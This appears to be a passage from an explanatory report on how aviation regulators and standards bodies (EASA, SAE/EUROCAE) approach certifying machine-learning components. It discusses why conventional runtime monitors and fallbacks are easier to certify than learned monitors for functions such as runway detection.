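EASA also describes a Simplex-like arrangement, in which a monitor checks the model's output and a traditional backup takes over if the check fails. Developers may use it to compensate for gaps in their evidence about the training process or in their ability to explain the model, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. The monitor may need to be independent of the model. At first, EASA will not accept applications whose learned components include anything at level A or B, because experience is limited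 and there is no agreed way to meet some of the most demanding objectives.

The concept paper is guidance that EASA intended as a basis for later rules. The agency published its first rule proposal in November 2025, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist or work with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

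In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of the next concept paper. EASA says the draft adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations in which the person is remote or absent. Systems in these operations cannot hand over to a pilot on board, so they depend more on automatic fallbacks.

### The unfinished industry standard

Since 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for learned components, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and nothing above level C in aircraft. The hypothetical runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues outlined for the FAA is at level A, so it would fall outside both this standard and EASA's initial limit.

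The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In its annual report that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as a standard under development. The working group's page at EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### Why a written limit is easier to certify

An engineer can trace an altitude limit from the hazard to a requirement and then to a line of code. Tests just below, at and just above the limit cover the behaviour that matters. DO-178C also requires confidence that software has no unintended functions, and a reviewer can confirm that this code does nothing else.

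Developers of a learned monitor cannot offer this evidence. SAE International and EUROCAE point out that people cannot directly understand the design of a learned model or trace its details to the function it should perform. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to the shift from written requirements to data. An autoencoder that monitors a runway detector has the same problem as the detector, so it needs its own training data, operating limits and measured error rate.

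If a safety case relies on a monitor to prevent catastrophic errors, the monitor itself will normally need a high assurance level. EASA does not yet accept machine-learning components at levels A and B, and the draft industry standard excludes them, so for now the monitor has to be conventional.

A certified rule can still miss most errors. Certification can establish that the software enforces a landing cone correctly, but in the runway experiment the cone excluded only 23% of the detector's errors. Most of the monitors that might catch the rest are learned.

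Designers can use a learned monitor alongside a conventional one if the conventional monitor can still trigger the fallback when the learned one raises no alarm. The safety case can then count only the errors that the conventional monitor catches, and any others that the learned monitor catches are an extra benefit. Developers still have to limit the learned monitor's false alarms, because each one triggers the fallback, which has its own risks.
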